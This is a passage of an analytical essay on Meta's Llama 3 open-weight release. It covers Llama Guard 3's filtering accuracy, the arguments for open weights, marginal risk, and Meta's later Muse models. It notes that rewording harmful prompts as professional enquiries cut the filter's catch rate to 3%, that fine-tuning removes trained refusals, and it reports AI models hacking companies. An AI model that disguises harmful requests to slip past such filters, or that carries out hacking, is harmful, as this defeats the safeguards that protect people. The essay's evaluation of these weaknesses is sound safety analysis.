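Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 answers are harmful. The filter catches 93 of them. It also flags 4% of the 9,900 harmless answers, which is 396. Only 93 of the 489 flagged answers, or about 19%, are harmful. In general, if p is the share of answers that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate,

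$$\text{Share of flagged answers that are harmful} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

| Share of all answers that are harmful | Share of flagged answers that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 43% | 95% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 1% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The first row corresponds to Meta's own test, in which Meta reports that 94.7% of flagged answers were harmful. This implies that about 43% of all answers in the test were harmful. Few real applications have a proportion that high.

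Tool use is harder for Llama Guard 3, which caught 88.4% of harmful answers there but also flagged 17.6% of harmless ones. At those rates, if 1 answer in 100 were harmful, only about 5% of flagged answers would be harmful.

False positives may be less common on everyday requests than on Meta's test. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a version of Llama Guard rejected 11 of 805 ordinary prompts (1.4%) and 22 of 1,000 prompts designed to provoke unnecessary refusals (2.2%). False positives can be more common in specialized applications. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the smaller 1B version of Llama Guard 3 blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries but also 6.4% of harmless clinical ones. One of Llama Guard's categories covers specialized medical advice, which may explain some of these mistakes.

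### How Llama Guard 3 does on other tests

Meta's later figures for Llama Guard 3 are much worse. Its model card for the successor, Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA reproduces, compares the two filters on a new internal test. In English, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 69% and a false-positive rate of 11%. The stated differences imply a recall of about 65% and a false-positive rate of about 14% for Llama Guard 3, compared with 93.1% and 4.0% in 2024. In the seven other languages, its implied recall was 45%. The drop may come from the test rather than a change in the filter, because the new test gives every hazard category equal weight and may use harder examples. Still, the 2024 figures were a poor guide to performance on other material. At the newer English rates, if 1 in 100 answers were harmful, fewer than 5% of the answers Llama Guard 3 flagged would be harmful.

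Independent tests also give lower scores. They mostly use F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged items that are harmful. Llama Guard 3 scored 93.9 out of 100 on Meta's 2024 English test. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 filters on prompts and answers in English and Chinese. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran several filters on six existing multilingual benchmarks and a new one of its own.

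| Test | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama Guard 4 | Best other existing filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, prompts | 73.1 | 66.5 | 91.2 |
| Wu and colleagues, final answers | 66.0 | 62.9 | 86.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, average on existing benchmarks | 60 | 55 | 77 |

In the first test, Llama Guard 3 scored about as low in English alone, so its lack of support for Chinese does not explain its low scores. Llama Guard 4 scored lower than Llama Guard 3 in both studies, although it matched or exceeded Llama Guard 3 overall in Meta's tests. The two scored almost the same on English answers.

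Some of the gap comes from differences in policy. *Lost in Localization* (2025) scores Llama Guard 3 at 66.6 for detecting self-harm content but 0.0 for insults. Meta's taxonomy has no category for insults, so the filter was not trained to flag them. Zhao and colleagues based their new benchmark on AI regulations from 13 jurisdictions, and many of those rules go beyond Meta's. Llama Guard 3 caught 34% of the benchmark's basic harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 3% of the safe ones. When the researchers rewrote harmful prompts to sound like professional or official enquiries, it caught only 3%, and most rival filters also did badly. Zhao and colleagues also introduced their own filter, which outperformed Llama Guard 3 on the benchmark, as expected, since they trained it on data from the same benchmark.

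Policy differences cannot explain the drop on Meta's later test, because that test used Meta's own 13 hazard categories. They probably don't explain the weaker results in other languages either. *SEALGuard* (2025) found that an 8B version of Llama Guard caught 58.8% of unsafe prompts in English but 49.6% in Southeast Asian languages. Llama Guard 3 is a useful first filter, but developers should test it on their application's traffic and languages before relying on it.

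### Who can leave the filter out

Wan and colleagues recommend Llama Guard 3 for models with "benevolent" hosts. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can put the filter between the model and its customers, who then cannot switch it off. They can still try to get a harmful request past it, but even an imperfect filter makes that harder.

Someone who downloads Llama 3 to misuse it can run the main model without Llama Guard 3. The 86% reduction in English violations then doesn't apply, and the only safeguard left is the refusals that Meta trained into the model, which further training can remove. The same limit applies to Meta's comparison with closed systems. Llama 3 matched or beat them on safety in every supported language with Llama Guard 3 attached, but only the providers of closed systems can make sure that every user's requests go through their filters.

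## What was Meta's case for releasing the weights, and how has it held up?

Meta concludes *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* by saying that its safety analyses came out well, so it would publish the models to speed up useful applications and let researchers scrutinise them and make them safer. It also hoped that other companies would follow its example. The argument depends on the judgement that release carried little risk, but Meta concedes that no testing can find every risk and that malicious developers may find new ways around the models' refusals.

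Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a broader case the same day in a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He mainly compared AI to Linux, the open-source operating system. In a passage that the policy writer Dean Ball reprints in Hyperdimensional's *Llama 3.1 and the "Path Forward"*, Zuckerberg recalled that big technology companies once built their own closed versions of Unix, but Linux overtook them, at first because it was cheap and developers could modify it, and later because it became more advanced and more secure. He expected AI to develop similarly.

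On safety, Zuckerberg separated unintended harm from deliberate misuse. He argued that openness helps prevent unintended harm because more people can inspect a model and find its faults. He relied on large institutions to counter misuse by individuals and small groups, since they can run the same models with far more computing power, much as Meta polices its social networks. In a passage that Nathan Lambert quotes in Interconnects, Zuckerberg argued that China would steal closed models anyway, because the weights fit on a thumb drive and most technology companies could not stop a capable spy. He concluded that closed development would leave the best models with a few large companies and America's adversaries, while startups and universities went without.

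Evidence can settle some of these questions, such as whether scrutiny gets faults fixed, whether defenders gain more than attackers, and whether companies can protect their weights. But people who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether concentrated power is worse than dangerous tools in more hands, because that is a value judgement.

Meta also had a commercial interest in releasing the weights. Zuckerberg said that releasing Llama does not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for companies that sell access to their models (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Ball and Lambert both describe the strategy as commoditizing a complement. Meta makes its money elsewhere, so it gains when AI models become cheap and rivals cannot charge much for them. Ball sees no conflict, because a release can be good for both Meta and the world. But a policy based partly on commercial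 interest may change if that interest changes. Lambert put the cost of Llama 3 at somewhat over $100 million and doubted that shareholders would be as relaxed about $1 billion.

### Does openness make a model safer?

Ball welcomed Llama 3 because it gave safety researchers full access to the internals of a leading model for the first time. The outside tests of Llama Guard 3 support him, because independent researchers could find its weaknesses by running it themselves. But this scrutiny did not lead to a better filter, since Llama Guard 4 scored lower than Llama Guard 3 in two of those tests.

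The comparison with Linux is weakest for repairs. Interconnects points out that many people can contribute small pieces of an operating system, while a language model needs centralized development and slower releases. An outsider who finds a fault in Llama 3 can retrain their own copy but cannot patch anyone else's. Linux users also want security fixes because a flaw puts their own machines at risk, whereas someone who uses a model for fraud has no reason to install an update that makes it refuse to help.

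Lambert supported the release but accused Meta of "open-washing". He argued that Llama 3.1 met none of the proposed definitions of open-source AI, because Meta described its training data only as "publicly available" and provided no documentation, while the head of Scale AI, a data company, was calling the model a major partnership. Lambert also objected to the licence, which requires anyone who distributes a model or dataset derived from Llama 3.1 to keep Meta's licence terms, and requires the names of derived models to begin with "Llama". Meta had relaxed one rule to let developers use Llama's outputs to train models outside the Llama family, but Lambert still thought the result was closer to freeware than to open source.

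The missing training data matter more for safety than the naming rules. Meta says it filtered out websites likely to contain unsafe content, but without the data, outsiders cannot check how well the filters worked or trace a harmful answer to the text behind it. Even so, researchers can learn much more from weights than from a closed model they can only query.

Some critics thought Meta could have delivered most of the benefits without publishing the weights, by offering cheap online access that included fine-tuning and by working with selected research groups. But a university that builds on an online service has to trust the company not to change it or shut it down, whereas it can keep using a downloaded copy of the weights.

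### Bad actors, rivals and theft

Because the release is permanent, Meta also cannot recall Llama 3 if someone discovers a dangerous use for it. Zuckerberg answers that defenders will have the same models and more computing power, an argument he developed in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He writes that if one person had a superhuman hacking system, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to secure their own systems. He cites Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which had recently used open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident.

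The argument is reasonable for software, where defenders can search their own code before an attacker does, though it assumes that people install the fixes. It is much weaker for biology, because a new vaccine takes far longer to test and manufacture than a software patch. Zuckerberg seems to accept that models alone would not be enough there, since he also asks governments to control dangerous materials and approve treatments faster. He adds that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "then we should adjust our strategy". A change of strategy would not affect weights that people already have, whereas a company can restrict an online service the same day.

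The theft argument has a different weakness, which is that theft may spread a model less widely than publication does. A thief has to get past security, and a government that succeeds may keep the model to itself, whereas publication gives it to every government and criminal group at once. Theft may also take time, and in the 2026 essay Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". If he is right, poor security at AI companies is at least as good a reason to improve security as to publish the weights. Meta's later decisions to keep some models closed also suggest that it sees value in trying to protect them.

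Ball acknowledged that developers in China now had a world-class model, and expected progress to speed up as a result. Lambert thought that openness had helped make the United States a technology leader. He argued that restricting open models would do more harm than good until researchers could measure near-catastrophic risks. Neither expected the licence to keep Llama away from rivals, and it has not. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted a Llama model older than Llama 3 for military use, which Meta's terms prohibited.

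### Marginal risk and the problem of precedent

Most of these disputes come down to what one compares the release with. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing tools and models:

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{with release}} - R_{\text{without release}}$$

The US agency NTIA applied this standard in July 2024 and recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them yet. Meta tried to estimate one part of ΔR in its biological and chemical trial.

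The trial could overstate or understate the risk Llama 3 adds. It compared Llama 3 with the internet alone, but an attacker without Llama 3 could still have used other companies' models, so the added risk may be smaller than the comparison suggests. The trial also measured only six hours of use with 2024 tools. The weights will remain available as people find better ways to fine-tune them and build software around them, so the risk may grow.

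The baseline for marginal risk also moves, because each release becomes one of the existing tools with which the next is compared. Suppose ten releases in a row each raise the probability of some attack by 5%. Each developer could fairly call its own contribution small, but the ten releases together would raise the probability by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

Some critics had a similar worry in 2024. They thought Llama 3 itself would probably do little harm and might even do good, but that Zuckerberg was committing Meta to releasing weights and that the company would find it hard to stop once models became dangerous. They would have been much happier if he had named a level of capability at which he would stop. He had not ruled out stopping, though. Nolan notes that Zuckerberg said on a podcast that year that a significant change in capabilities might make a model unsafe to release.

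Ball thought the critics had a credibility problem. The Center for AI Safety, he wrote, had in effect proposed banning open models considerably weaker than Llama 3.1. Gladstone AI, in a report for the US State Department, had proposed making it a felony to publish the weights of a model like Llama 3.1. Llama 3 is good evidence that those thresholds were too low, but it doesn't help much in setting a sensible one. Ball acknowledged that the warnings might prove right for later models.

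### Has the prediction of low harm come true?

There seems to be no public record of a biological or chemical attack involving Llama 3. That is welcome, but it is weak support for Meta's judgement, because such attacks are rare anyway. If they happen independently at an average rate of λ per year, the probability of seeing none in t years is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

If there would be one serious attack every 20 years without Llama 3, the probability of none in the 2.4 years since its release is 89%. If Llama 3 had tripled that rate, the probability would still be 70%. The absence of attacks is therefore almost as likely if the release was a serious mistake. The trials with human participants, though flawed, are more informative.

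More ordinary misuse is hard to trace to a particular model. Meta has no logs from people who run Llama 3 on their own computers, and a phishing email rarely shows which model wrote it. In July 2024, Time reported warnings from AI safety specialists that powerful open models had already contributed to harms such as deepfakes. The Llama 3 models Meta released that month are a poor example of this because they produce only text.

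Official assessments of Llama 3 are scarce. Ball notes that it was among the first models to fall into the European Union's "systemic risk" category, but the EU based that classification on training compute, not evidence of harm. Lambert noticed that Meta mentioned no government testing before release, although Anthropic had recently said that the UK's AI Safety Institute ran such tests on one of its models.

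### What Meta did next

In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which made uplift part of its release policy. Meta would treat a model as high risk if it significantly helped someone carry out a catastrophic attack, and would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. The 2024 letter had stated no such limit. But Meta's reporting got worse. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, found that Meta said it had tested Llama 4, its 2025 model family, for biological and cyber threats but had not published the results. The Llama 3 report has gaps, but it at least describes how the trials worked.

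In 2024 Zuckerberg predicted that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry from 2025. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Meta later abandoned Llama, which had done only moderately well with users and in independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, a proprietary model, as a clean break from Llama. Safety may have been one reason for making it proprietary, but cost and competition could explain the decision equally well.

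Meta's safety reporting improved with Muse Spark, its closed model. Meta introduced a stricter framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework covers open and closed models and adds loss of control to the risks Meta assesses. The company promised reports with test results, the reasoning behind each release and remaining limitations. It also tested Muse Spark both with and without safeguards, which addresses the main complaint about the Llama 3 trials. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judges the remaining risk acceptable specifically for use within Meta AI, its own assistant.

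Three months later, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gave the updated model a higher risk rating. Before safeguards, the model reached Meta's "high risk" threshold, though not for loss of control. With several layers of safeguards in place, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model.

Meta then returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. Its model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would also open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, a much larger model. Meta followed with the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, on 15 October. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents the model as built for coding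 and for agents that carry out tasks on their own. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta intends to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

The permanence of a release is a more serious problem for Muse Spark Open than it was for Llama 3. Meta's safeguards for Muse Spark included filtered training data, safety training, filters in its products and automated monitoring of live traffic. Of these, only the data filtering is hard to undo once someone has downloaded the model, and they could still try to teach the model what Meta left out. If an open model would be high risk without safeguards, a low risk rating for the same model inside Meta's products is no reason to think it is safe to release.

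Reactions to the new policy split much as they had in 2024. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought it could control something far more capable, and called for a pause. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open models help people defend themselves against AI-assisted hacking, but warned that if everyone relied on Meta's models, only Meta would benefit.

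Zuckerberg has also given up some of his authority over releases, at least formally. Meta's independent board can now approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He acknowledges that he still controls the company, and a controlling shareholder can usually replace directors who disagree with him.
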